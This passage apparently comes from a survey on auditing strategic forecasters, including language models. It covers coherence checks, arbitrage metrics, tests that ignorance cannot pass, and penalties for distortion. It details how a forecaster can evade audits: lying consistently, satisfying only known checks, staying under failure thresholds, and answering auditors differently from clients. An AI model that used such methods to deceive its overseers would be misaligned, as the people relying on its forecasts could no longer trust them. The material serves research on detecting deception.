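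*Two Measures of Incoherence* (1998), an earlier preprint by the same three researchers, divided the guaranteed loss only by what one side or the other could lose. That can give odd results at extreme prices. If the forecaster prices both claims at $1, a trader who sells them to her can't lose on either bet, so dividing by the trader's possible losses makes the degree of incoherence infinite. Dividing by everything at risk gives 50%.

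*Notes on measuring inconsistency in probabilistic logic* (De Bona and Finger, 2014) showed that two of these measures also give the forecasts' distance from coherence. The guaranteed profit divided by everything at risk equals the smallest x for which the forecasts can be made coherent by moving each by at most x. In the example, both forecasts must move 10 points, to 50%. If the trader may instead stake up to one share on each claim, its guaranteed profit equals the smallest total change that makes the forecasts coherent, which is 20 points here.

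De Bona and Finger adapted this second measure from the philosopher Julia Staffel, who allowed only bets of exactly one share or none. They found that this restriction missed some contradictory forecasts, so they allowed fractions of a share. The two measures can differ a lot for large sets of forecasts. If the forecaster makes the same mistake on another, unrelated pair of claims, the second measure doubles to 40 points, but the first stays at 10% because it counts only the worst contradiction per dollar.

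An auditor can also use the distance interpretation to put a lower bound on distortion. If the forecaster's private beliefs are coherent and the first measure is 10%, at least one of her forecasts must differ from her belief by 10 percentage points or more. But a measure of zero doesn't limit how far her forecasts can be from her beliefs.

### Finding the best set of bets

With more than two claims, a computer can search for the trader's best bets by linear programming, a standard method for maximising a quantity under linear constraints. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, write the first measure as

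max over b of min over j of Σ bᵢ(Mᵢⱼ − pᵢ).

Here pᵢ is the price of claim i, bᵢ is the number of shares the trader buys (negative for a sale), and Mᵢⱼ is 1 if claim i is true in outcome j and 0 otherwise. The sizes of the bets can total at most 1. The trader chooses the bets, and taking the minimum over outcomes counts only guaranteed profit.

In one of their examples, a language model gave a 40% chance that a stock's return would fall in one range, 38.33% that it would fall in the range next to it, and 81.67% that it would fall in either. The chances for the two parts add up to only 78.33%. A trader that buys a third of a share of each part and sells a third of a share of the whole makes about 1.1 cents in every outcome.

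Adding claims to the set can never lower this measure, because the trader can always ignore them. So an auditor can't compare two forecasters fairly unless he asks both about the same claims.

### Consistency checks on language models

In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) looked for answers that break simple logical rules, so that they could find mistakes in AI systems whose answers people can't verify. GPT-4, for example, made forecasts in which a sports record got worse over time, which can't happen.

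Their scores for different kinds of contradiction had no common unit. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, supplied one by calculating arbitrage against a market maker that changes its prices as people trade. Since prices move against the trader, its profit is limited and there is no need to divide by the stakes. Suppose the forecaster's prices are f₁, …, fₙ and the trader moves them to p₁, …, pₙ. On each claim, the trader earns

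- ln(pᵢ/fᵢ) if the claim is true,
- ln((1 − pᵢ)/(1 − fᵢ)) if it is false,
- nothing if the forecast was conditional and the condition fails.

The arbitrage metric is the largest total that the trader can guarantee by its choice of new prices. For a claim priced at p and its negation priced at q, this comes to

−2 ln( √(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q) ).

When both claims are priced at 60 cents, the trader moves both prices to 50 cents. It gains 22.3 cents on the claim that turns out false and loses 18.2 cents on the one that turns out true, for a profit of about 4.1 cents either way. A contradiction of the same size scores higher when a price is near 0% or 100%. Prices of 50% and 60% add up to 10 points too much and score 0.01, while 89% and 1% add up to 10 points too little and score about 0.057.

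Paleka and colleagues tested language models with ten kinds of check. They took 242 questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold and 1,000 questions written by a language model from news articles, all settled by September 2024. From these they built 500 groups of related questions for each check, and asked the models each question in a group separately. They compared each model's arbitrage with its accuracy, measured by the average squared error of its forecasts (the Brier score). In the table, a positive correlation means that models with more arbitrage tended to be less accurate.

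| Check | What it requires | Correlation, site questions | Correlation, news questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | A and "not A" add up to 100% | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | Two wordings of a question get the same forecast | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Consequence | If A implies B, B is at least as likely as A | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| And | "A and B" is within the limits that A and B allow | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Or | "A or B" is within the limits that A and B allow | 0.14 | −0.24 |
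| And-or | A plus B equals "A or B" plus "A and B" | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| But | "A or B" equals A plus "B but not A" | 0.20 | 0.63 |
| Conditional | A times "B if A" equals "A and B" | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Chained conditional | The same for three claims | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Expected evidence | A equals the average of "A if B" and "A if not B", weighted by the chance of B | 0.20 | −0.11 |
| All ten | | 0.62 | 0.49 |

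The conditional checks predicted accuracy well, but several other checks barely did. The sample had only 15 combinations of model and prompt, and Paleka and colleagues left out any that did worse than guessing. They also acknowledge that better models tend to be more accurate and more consistent. For comparison, the models' error rates on a college-level exam correlated with forecasting error at 0.55 on the site questions and 0.38 on the news questions.

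Even capable models of the time often gave inconsistent forecasts. OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model, scored at least 0.01 on 58% of the negation checks built from site questions. Paleka and colleagues also published 3,000 groups of questions about events up to 2028, which anyone can use to measure consistency years before the outcomes are known.

Andrews and Sarkar tested 15 more recent models on stock returns. They divided the possible next-day returns into four ranges and asked for the probability of each of the 14 events these ranges can form, each in a separate session. The guaranteed profit averaged 0.2% of the total stake for the most coherent model, GPT-OSS-120B, and 20% for the least coherent, Mistral Small 3.2. By the distance interpretation, any coherent set of forecasts would typically differ from Mistral's by at least 20 percentage points on at least one of the 14 events. The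 models' squared errors varied far less, from 0.197 to 0.216, but ranking the models by squared error gave largely the same order as ranking them by guaranteed profit (a rank correlation of 0.91).

The arbitrage also depended on how Andrews and Sarkar questioned the model. It increased when they added questions linking two stocks or several days, and when they showed the model a news headline about the company. Irrelevant details in the prompt could raise the arbitrage tenfold. So a high figure may be due to the prompt as much as to the forecaster.

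### What happens when forecasts are adjusted to remove arbitrage

The trader's calculation also produces a coherent set of prices, which might be used to improve the forecasts. Paleka and colleagues built a forecaster that asks GPT-4o-mini a question and some related ones, works out the trader's prices, and reports the corrected answer to the original question. They could repeat this process on the corrected answers, and the table shows the results for news questions after four rounds.

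| Checks used for the correction | Arbitrage on those checks | Average arbitrage on all ten | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 0.030 | 0.185 |
| Negation | from 0.036 to 0.004 | 0.046 | 0.201 |
| Paraphrase | from 0.013 to 0.002 | 0.026 | 0.175 |
| Negation and paraphrase | from 0.036 to 0.003 and from 0.013 to 0.001 | 0.031 | 0.202 |
| Expected evidence | from 0.015 to 0.007 | 0.017 | 0.173 |

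The correction always worked on the checks it used. But correcting for negation made the forecasts less accurate and increased contradictions elsewhere. The forecaster's failure rate on "and" checks rose from 20% to 65%. Paleka and colleagues conclude that the method doesn't reliably improve accuracy or consistency on other checks.

This is consistent with a known theorem that moving a set of forecasts to the nearest coherent set reduces its total squared error whatever happens. The theorem covers the whole set, while the corrected forecaster reports only one forecast from each set and corrects the next question against a different set. For example, moving forecasts of 60% for a claim and 60% for its negation to 50% each reduces the total error from 0.52 to 0.50, but if the claim is true, the error on the claim rises from 0.16 to 0.25.

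Training a model to avoid arbitrage can also have unwanted effects. In the preprint *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, Dragonevskiy (2026) trained small language models against a trader that profited from their contradictions. Arbitrage between claims and their negations fell about a hundredfold, and the improvement carried over to a more complex check that wasn't used in training. But in half the runs, the model's forecasts became coherent but uninformative. Adding a reward for calibration fixed this. The largest model, with 7 billion parameters, had very low arbitrage and was nearly certain on most questions, which Dragonevskiy interprets partly as overconfidence.

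### Shifting every related forecast together

A strategic forecaster can avoid arbitrage entirely by lying consistently. Suppose the analyst again wants to say 60% for her asset when she believes 50%. She also believes that the company has an 80% chance of strong earnings if the asset wins and a 30% chance if it doesn't, for an overall chance of 55%. She can take her honest probabilities for all possible outcomes, multiply those in which the asset wins by 1.5, and then rescale all the probabilities to total 100%.

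| Forecast | Honest | Distorted |
|---|---|---|
| The asset wins | 50% | 60% |
| The asset doesn't win | 50% | 40% |
| Strong earnings | 55% | 60% |
| Strong earnings if the asset wins | 80% | 80% |
| Strong earnings if it doesn't | 30% | 30% |
| The asset wins and earnings are strong | 40% | 48% |
| The asset wins if earnings are strong | about 73% | 80% |

The distorted forecasts all come from one set of probabilities, so they are coherent and would remain so however many claims were added. A trader who shares the forecaster's private beliefs still expects to profit by selling her the asset, but the asset might win, so the profit isn't guaranteed and the arbitrage measure doesn't count it.

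Adding more checks or hiding them cannot expose this kind of lie. Andrews and Sarkar give the extreme example of a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150%. Those forecasts are absurd, but no check can find a contradiction in them.

A larger set does force her to distort more forecasts. She had to raise her forecast for the claim about earnings from 55% to 60% to keep it consistent with the rest. Earnings may come out long before the contest between the assets is over. The client can then test those forecasts against results, but he needs a betting test rather than an arbitrage measure to do so.

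A forecaster's prices can also be coherent every day and still swing from one day to the next. Traders can exploit these swings even though no single day's prices show any arbitrage.

### Satisfying only the checks that are run

If the analyst knows which checks her client runs, she doesn't need a complete set of false probabilities. Suppose he only compares the probability that her asset wins with the probability that it doesn't. She can say 60% and 40%, and leave her forecasts about earnings unchanged. Her conditional forecasts of 80% and 30% now imply a 60% chance of strong earnings, but she still says 55%. The client would need an expected-evidence check to find this contradiction, because 60% and 40% add up to 100% and pass his negation check.

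She may not have to satisfy the checks exactly, because auditors allow for small errors. Paleka and colleagues count a check as failed if its score is 0.01 or higher. The table shows what happens if she believes a claim is 50% likely, reports 60%, and adjusts her forecast for its negation by different amounts.

| Forecast for the negation | Profit as a share of everything at risk | Arbitrage metric |
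|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5% | 0.0102 |
| 45% | 2.5% | 0.0026 |
| 40% | 0% | 0 |

If she leaves the negation at 50%, she narrowly fails. With 59% for the claim, she would score 0.008 and pass. Her client buys because of the 60% in all three cases, so he is harmed equally, although the measured arbitrage ranges from 5% to zero. *Degrees of incoherence, Dutch bookability & guidance value* (2022) argues more generally that a person's exposure to guaranteed losses is a poor measure of how well their probabilities guide their actions, and that scores rewarding honest probabilities measure this better.

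Comparing more claims at once can reveal contradictions that smaller checks miss. Suppose at most one of three assets can win a prize, and the analyst gives each a 40% chance. An auditor who checks two forecasts at a time finds no contradiction, since any two add up to 80%. But a trader can sell her three contracts at 40 cents each, one for each asset, that pay $1 if that asset wins. The trader collects $1.20 and owes at most $1.

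The auditor can't check every combination of claims, however. Dragonevskiy relates the difficulty of the check to the number of claims a trader may combine. If that number is fixed, a computer can run all the checks in time polynomial in the total number of claims. Deciding whether the whole set is coherent is NP-complete, and no known method for it is always fast. An auditor who limits the size of the combinations will therefore usually miss some contradictions that only larger ones would reveal.

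Hiding the checks keeps the analyst from tailoring her forecasts to them. Paleka and colleagues suggest drawing checks at random, or having an adversary write checks that a forecaster is likely to fail. If the analyst contradicts herself on 5% of the checks that the auditor might draw, 59 random checks have a 95% chance of including at least one contradiction. If she does so on only 1%, he needs 299 checks for the same chance. She must also be unable to revise her forecasts after seeing the checks.

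The auditor should also hide who is asking. An analyst could tell her client 60% and an auditor 50%, and each set of answers would be coherent by itself. A trader that sells to her at the client's price and buys at the auditor's makes 10 cents without risk on each pair of $1 contracts. Dragonevskiy shows that a language model can develop such differences without any motive. If its training texts come from two groups of writers who disagree and write in different styles, the model learns to answer according to the style of the question. In the tests on small models, traders could make up to 15% of the stake from contradictions between question formats or between claims and their negations.

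Honest forecasters also contradict themselves, so a failed check isn't evidence of a motive. GPT-4o-mini had no stake in the outcomes and failed 43% of the negation checks on news questions. The auditor could compare how often the analyst contradicts herself about her own asset and about assets she has no stake in. If she does so much more often about her own, he has a reason to look closer, though that asset may just be harder to forecast. If she doesn't, she may be honest, or she may have shifted all the related forecasts together so that they stay consistent.

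## What must a finite test contain to make honest forecasting pay?

A finite test needs a source of knowledge other than the forecaster, because otherwise someone who knows nothing about the events can pass. It also needs a penalty larger than the forecaster's gain from distorting her forecasts, or she will misreport the true chances even when she knows them.

### Passing a test without knowing anything

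*The reproducible properties of correct forecasts* (Sandroni, 2003) proves a limit on any test of a single forecaster that reaches a verdict after a fixed number of days. Suppose an honest expert passes the test with at least 95% probability, whatever process produces the events. Then someone who knows the test but nothing about the events can choose her forecasts at random in a way that passes with at least 95% probability on every possible sequence of results.

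Foster and Vohra (2011), in *Calibration*, point out that a one-day test practically has to pass everyone, because anyone can say 50%. That forecast must pass whether or not the event happens, since an expert who honestly gives it would otherwise fail half the time.

Longer tests can be just as easy to pass. In an example from *Testable forecasts* (Pomatto, 2021), the client passes the forecaster if her forecasts gave the actual results a higher probability than a benchmark did. Suppose the benchmark is 50% every day for ten days. The forecaster picks one of the 1,024 possible sequences at random, gives it a probability of zero, and shares its probability equally among the others. Each of those now has a probability of 1/1,023 instead of 1/1,024, so she fails only if the sequence she ruled out is the one that happens. Whatever the results, the chance of that is 1 in 1,024. On most days her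 forecast is almost exactly 50%, and the client learns nothing from it.

Sandroni's proof treats the test as a game between the forecaster and Nature, who chooses the process behind the events. Suppose Nature moves first and picks a process at random, with odds the forecaster knows. A random choice among processes is itself a process, just as drawing a coin from a bag and tossing it is one way of producing heads and tails. The forecaster can therefore calculate the true chance of each day's event and report it. Since the test passes honest experts, she passes with at least 95% probability.

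By the minimax theorem, the order of moves in such a game doesn't matter, provided both players can randomise. The forecaster can guarantee as high a chance of passing when she chooses her odds first as when she sees Nature's odds first. So a single random strategy passes with at least 95% probability against every process, including one that is certain to produce a particular sequence. Sandroni uses a version of the theorem that Ky Fan proved in 1953.

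A betting test with a 5% false-alarm rate and a fixed deadline meets the conditions of the theorem. Keeping the test secret doesn't necessarily help either. Foster and Vohra note that a forecaster can treat a secret test as a random draw from known tests, and that if each of those tests passes honest experts, so does the random draw. But the forecaster needs to know the odds of the draw, so secrecy still helps if she doesn't know how likely the client is to choose each test.

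However, the theorem guarantees only that she passes, and the forecasts that achieve this may be useless to her. Jain and Perchet also calculated what an expert who doesn't know the process can earn under their calibration test. If the process is a Markov chain, where each day's chances depend only on the day before, she can guarantee about what she would earn by revealing nothing. In the earlier example with chances of 80% and 20%, that means saying 50% every day, so the client never buys and she earns nothing. An expert who knows the process can earn $15 a day by blurring. The client therefore has more to fear from an expert who knows the process than from one who doesn't.

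### Tests that ignorance can't pass

*Calibration and Expert Testing* (Olszewski, 2015) surveys the research that followed and describes it as "strategic hypothesis testing". Each way around Sandroni's theorem drops one of its assumptions.

The test can include an assumption about the process that generates the events. Suppose the client knows that the events behave like tosses of a single coin but doesn't know its bias. He asks the forecaster for the bias and rejects any forecasts that change over time. He compares her answer with the predictions of an imaginary Bayesian who starts out thinking every bias is equally likely. She passes if her answer gave the observed results a higher probability than the Bayesian's predictions did.

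With 100 tosses, a forecaster who says 50% passes if there are between 40 and 60 heads, which happens about 96% of the time if the coin is fair. But the Bayesian considers all 101 possible numbers of heads equally likely, and no single answer passes for more than 21 of them. Therefore, if Nature draws the bias evenly from all possible values, an ignorant forecaster has at most a 21% chance of passing, however she randomises. With 10,000 tosses, her chance falls to about 3%.

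She can't pass the test by copying the Bayesian, because the Bayesian's forecasts change as the results come in, and no coin with a fixed bias would justify them. Pomatto proves that, in general, a client can test for knowledge with error rates as low as he likes if and only if some Bayesian who considers only the permitted processes would make predictions far from those of every permitted process. Markov chains meet this condition. Some economists represent doubt about a model by the set of all processes within a given relative entropy of it, and that set doesn't meet the condition.

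If the client narrows the assumptions and wrongly excludes an honest expert's process, he rejects that expert without looking at their record. Narrowing the assumptions can also make a test impossible. If the permitted processes differ only in the chance of the first event, the later results don't help distinguish them.

This test is much better at detecting ignorance than lies. If the analyst knows that each of her claims has a 50% chance of being true but says 60%, she still passes about 54% of the time after 100 claims.

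A client can also compare experts. In *Testing Multiple Forecasters*, Feinberg and Stewart (2008) check each expert's calibration separately for every combination of forecasts. If one expert says 40% and another says 30% on the same days, the event can't happen on both 40% and 30% of those days, so at least one expert eventually fails. Feinberg and Stewart prove that an expert who knows the truth is certain to pass in the long run, and that an ignorant one fails for all but a (technically defined) small set of possible truths.

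Comparing the analyst with a rival also catches blurring, such as forecasting 60% every day when her asset's chance of winning is 70% on some days and 50% on others. A rival who can tell these days apart forecasts 70% or 50% accordingly. The asset wins 70% of the time on the days when the rival says 70%, so the analyst's 60% forecasts fail if the test groups forecasts finely enough. In a betting test, the rival could bet against her and would typically turn $1 into $20 in about 143 questions.

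A comparison test needs a rival who knows the truth and doesn't share the analyst's motive. If both experts earn commissions on the same asset and blur their forecasts in the same way, the forecasts never differ and both experts pass. Foster and Vohra also report a result by Olszewski and Sandroni that if nobody knows the truth, false experts can each pass, without coordinating, a comparison designed to find an informed expert. Feinberg and Stewart describe a stricter version that almost never passes two false experts together, but it also fails some true ones.

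A test can also be quick to run but require an ignorant forecaster to solve problems that are too hard to compute in practice. Fortnow and Vohra (2009) constructed such a test in *The Complexity of Forecast Testing*. In one version, the test reads the sequence of results as a large number followed by a list of its prime factors. The forecaster fails if the list is correct and she gave it less than, say, a 5% chance after seeing the number.

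An honest expert has less than a 5% chance of failing, because if she correctly gives some factors a 3% chance, they appear only 3% of the time. But an ignorant forecaster who is sure to pass must give at least 5% to the right factors of every number. Anyone could then find the factors by drawing guesses from her forecasts and checking them by multiplication, which would take about 20 tries on average. Nobody knows a fast way to factor large numbers on an ordinary computer, and much commercial encryption depends on this. The 2006 working paper by Fortnow and Vohra has a stronger version that would require such a forecaster to solve any problem a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory and unlimited time.

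But asset prices don't reveal the factors of large numbers, and ordinary tests are much easier to beat. *Expressible inspections* (2013) notes that researchers have found, for each calibration test, a polynomial-time strategy that passes it without any knowledge. So limits on computation protect a client only if his test exploits them.

Finally, the client could ask for a complete theory instead of daily forecasts. Olszewski and Sandroni (2008), in *Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests*, say that there are tests an ignorant forecaster can't pass, but that these tests have to use the forecasts an expert would have made after results that never occurred. The client would therefore need the expert's whole program. Foster and Vohra add that such a test can take extremely long to fail an ignorant forecaster.

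### Why a small gain always moves the forecast

*The principal-agent approach to testing experts* points out that this research doesn't specify how anyone benefits from learning whether an expert is genuine. To make honesty worthwhile for the expert, the client needs to know what the expert gains by lying.

Suppose the analyst believes a claim has probability p and reports p + d. The client charges her c times the squared error of her forecast. Her expected charge is

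c · p(1 − p) + c · d².

She pays the first term even if she is honest, so the lie costs her c · d². If she also gains g per unit of distortion from outside, she chooses d to maximise

g · d − c · d²,

which gives d = g/(2c). The gain rises in proportion to the distortion, while the penalty rises with its square. Near honesty the penalty is therefore always smaller than the gain, and no finite c makes d exactly zero.

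With g = 0.2 and c = 1, she overstates her forecasts by 10 percentage points, which gains her 0.02 and loses her 0.01. With c = 10, she overstates them by 1 percentage point, which gains her 0.002 and loses her 0.001. The client needs c > g/(2t) to keep the overstatement below a tolerance t.

Unlike the calibration measures that Haghtalab and colleagues criticised, squared error is a proper score, meaning that honest forecasts get the best expected score when the forecaster has no outside interest. But the problem with outside gains affects every proper score that varies continuously with the forecast. Let v(q) be the difference between the score for a forecast of q if the event happens and the score if it doesn't. The expected loss from saying q when you believe p, plus the loss from saying p when you believe q, is

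(q − p) · (v(q) − v(p)).

As q approaches p, both factors shrink towards zero, so the loss shrinks faster than the distortion.

A penalty proportional to the distortion would solve this, since she would be honest whenever the penalty rate exceeded g. Jain and Perchet mention a model by Guo and Shmaya with a penalty of this kind, based on the expected distance between the forecasts and the true chances. A client who sees only forecasts and results can't calculate that distance for a single forecast. Making her round to the nearest 10% doesn't help either. With g = 0.2 and c = 10, she would report 60% for any belief between 54% and 60%, but honest rounding would give 50% for beliefs below 55%.

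If the client knew g and c, he could subtract g/(2c) from every forecast. This would recover the forecaster's true belief as long as her gain depended on the corrected forecast in the same way, because she would keep adding the same amount. It fails near 100%, where she has no room to add that much.

### Commissions and other sudden gains

The analyst's $20 commission is harder to offset, because she earns all of it once her forecast reaches 60%. If she believes 50%, reporting 60% costs her 0.01c, so c must exceed $2,000 to deter her. If she believes 58%, c must exceed $50,000. However large c is, she will still round up beliefs close enough to 60%.

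Large values of c make an honest forecaster's income unpredictable. If c is $2,000, an honest forecast of 20% costs her $80 if the event doesn't happen and $1,280 if it does, an average of $320. The client could add a fixed fee to cover the average, but she would still bear the risk.

He could also make the gain less sudden by choosing his buying threshold at random after she forecasts. If he draws it uniformly between 50% and 70%, each extra percentage point raises her expected commission by $1, so g is $100. With c at $2,000, she overstates a 50% belief by only 2.5 points instead of reporting 60%. But he sometimes buys when he shouldn't, or fails to buy when he should.

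The simplest solution is to offset the commission. If he knows about it and reduces her fee by $20 whenever he buys, g is zero and even a small c makes honesty her best choice. Knowing her outside income may therefore help him more than a stricter test would.

### Pass-or-fail limits and continuous charges

A pass-or-fail limit gives the forecaster no reason to be more honest than it requires. Suppose the client could measure distortion exactly and severely penalized any distortion above 5 points. The forecaster would overstate by 5 points, however little she gained. The table compares her best distortion under this limit and under a quadratic penalty.

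| Outside gain g | Quadratic charge, c = 1 | Quadratic charge, c = 10 | Limit of 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 1 point | 0.1 points | 5 points |
| 0.2 | 10 points | 1 point | 5 points |
| 2 | as far as she can go | 10 points | 5 points |

The quadratic charge works better against small interests, and the limit works better against large ones. A client who doesn't know how much the forecaster has to gain could use both. With c = 10 and the same limit, the forecaster would overstate by 0.1, 1 and 5 points.

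In practice he can't measure distortion exactly, and any limit based on results has to allow for bad luck. A betting test on 1,000 claims, for example, tolerates about 4 points of distortion on each. The quadratic charge needs no such allowance, because he can apply it to every result separately.

He can also turn a betting test into a continuous charge. Suppose his trader believes the chance is 50%, and the analyst pays him $1,000 for each unit the logarithm of the trader's capital rises and receives $1,000 for each unit it falls. If she says 60% when the chance is 50%, she expects to pay about $20.40, slightly more than her commission. She no longer benefits from watching the trader's capital and stopping just below $20, because she has already paid for each lie.

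An honest forecaster never loses on average under this scheme. If the true chance is 60% and she says so, she receives $182 when the asset wins and pays $223 when it doesn't. She gains about $20 on average, which the client pays because his trader was wrong. But for small lies, the charge is still close to quadratic in the size of the lie, so the client would need about $24,000 per unit to deter her from reporting 58% as 60%.

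### What the client has to specify

The unexploitability criterion does not settle any of this. A finite version that could hold a strategic forecaster to account must specify at least six things before the first forecast.

| What the client specifies | Strategy it blocks | Cost to an honest forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| The traders and their weights | Filling the list with friendly traders, or claiming later that a successful trader had little weight | She may have to share private data so that some trader can recognise blurred forecasts |
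| Each trader's starting capital, and the largest order she must accept | Distorting prices when traders are short of money | She can lose real money through bad luck |
| When each claim must resolve | Moving distortions to claims that take years to settle | Her long-range forecasts don't count |
| The last day, or the chance of stopping after each day, and who holds her deposit until all results are in | Lying just before she leaves | She has to wait for her money |
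| The penalty relative to her outside gain | Lies that earn more than they cost | Her income becomes less predictable |
| Whether she can influence the events | Making false or harmful forecasts come true | Some of her forecasts go unused |

Sandroni's theorem implies that a forecaster who knows nothing about the process can pass the test if the traders know nothing about it either and the client assumes nothing about it. At least one trader, such as a rival expert or a Bayesian who considers only plausible processes, should therefore represent outside knowledge.

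Real bets can put a substantial amount of an honest forecaster's money at risk. In the earlier example, traders had to sell the analyst 200 shares on each claim before lying stopped paying. If she honestly charges 50 cents and traders who wrongly disagree with her still trade that many shares, she gains or loses $100 on each claim. Over 1,000 claims she breaks even on average, but luck typically leaves her about $3,200 up or down.

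The horizon matters because a forecaster who knows which day is her last has no future business to lose by lying that day. A deposit can still deter her if she doesn't get it back until her final claims have resolved. It has to cover what she could earn by lying before results come out. If results take 1,000 days and lying earns her $20 a day, the deposit has to cover $20,000.

### Forecasts that change the events

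So far, the analyst's forecasts have had no effect on whether her asset wins. Suppose instead that investors follow her advice, so that the asset has a 90% chance of winning if she says at least 60% and a 10% chance otherwise. Forecasts of 90% and 10% are then both correct. Each is calibrated and has an expected squared error of 0.09, and no trader can expect to profit from either. The tests therefore give her no reason to prefer 10%, and she will choose 90% because it earns her the commission.

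A proper score can reward a false forecast even when the forecaster gains nothing outside the score. Suppose the asset's chance of winning is 20% plus 0.4 times her forecast. The only accurate forecast is one third, which has an expected squared error of about 0.222. If she forecasts 0%, the chance falls to 20% and her expected squared error falls to 0.2, which is a better score.

Each day, after the forecaster gives her forecast, the client could decide at random whether to use it or keep it sealed until the result is known, and score only the sealed forecasts. Ignoring outside gains, her best forecast is then the chance that the asset would win if nobody acted on the forecast.

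This makes outside gains harder to control. If he seals one forecast in ten, she can profit on nine days in ten but is penalized for errors on only one. He has to make c nine times as large to keep the distortion at its original g/(2c). He also loses the use of a tenth of her forecasts.

### How existing proposals compare with the list

Kosoy's inequality for forecasters built like LIA specifies the traders, their weights and their budgets, but not the other four requirements. Betting tests add a false-alarm rate and can work with or without a known deadline, but the client still has to decide the penalty for failing.

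Jain and Perchet relate the penalty to the expert's gain, but their guarantee is a long-run average. They note that records may not settle down at a uniform speed across strategies and processes unless the client assumes more about how events depend on each other. Pomatto also considers tests with a fixed deadline, and shows that for a given number of observations and a given minimum chance of passing a true expert, some likelihood-comparison test is the hardest for an ignorant forecaster to pass. In this approach, the penalty for failing is fixed. If an ignorant forecaster judges her strategy by its worst case, the 100-toss coin test deters her when the penalty is more than about a quarter of the reward for passing. An expert who knows that the coin is fair still wants to take the test unless the penalty is about 27 times the reward.

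Other work addresses limits on computation but not on time. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) notes that the theory of logical inductors gives no effective estimates of how much computation a reasoner needs for various tasks, and suggests improving the theory to provide them. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (2023) proposes a related criterion for agents that make decisions. Each hypothesis consists of recommended choices and promised rewards. The agent must test every efficiently computable hypothesis infinitely often and follow those whose promised rewards materialize. Computationally limited agents can meet this criterion, but it sets no deadline for first testing any given hypothesis.

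That criterion also concerns how well the agent does for itself, not how honest it is. If one available option always guarantees a certain payoff, an agent that meets the criterion learns to earn at least that much. An analyst who could guarantee herself $20 a day by falsely saying 60% would learn to earn at least $20 a day, and she could do it by lying unless her client penalised the lie.
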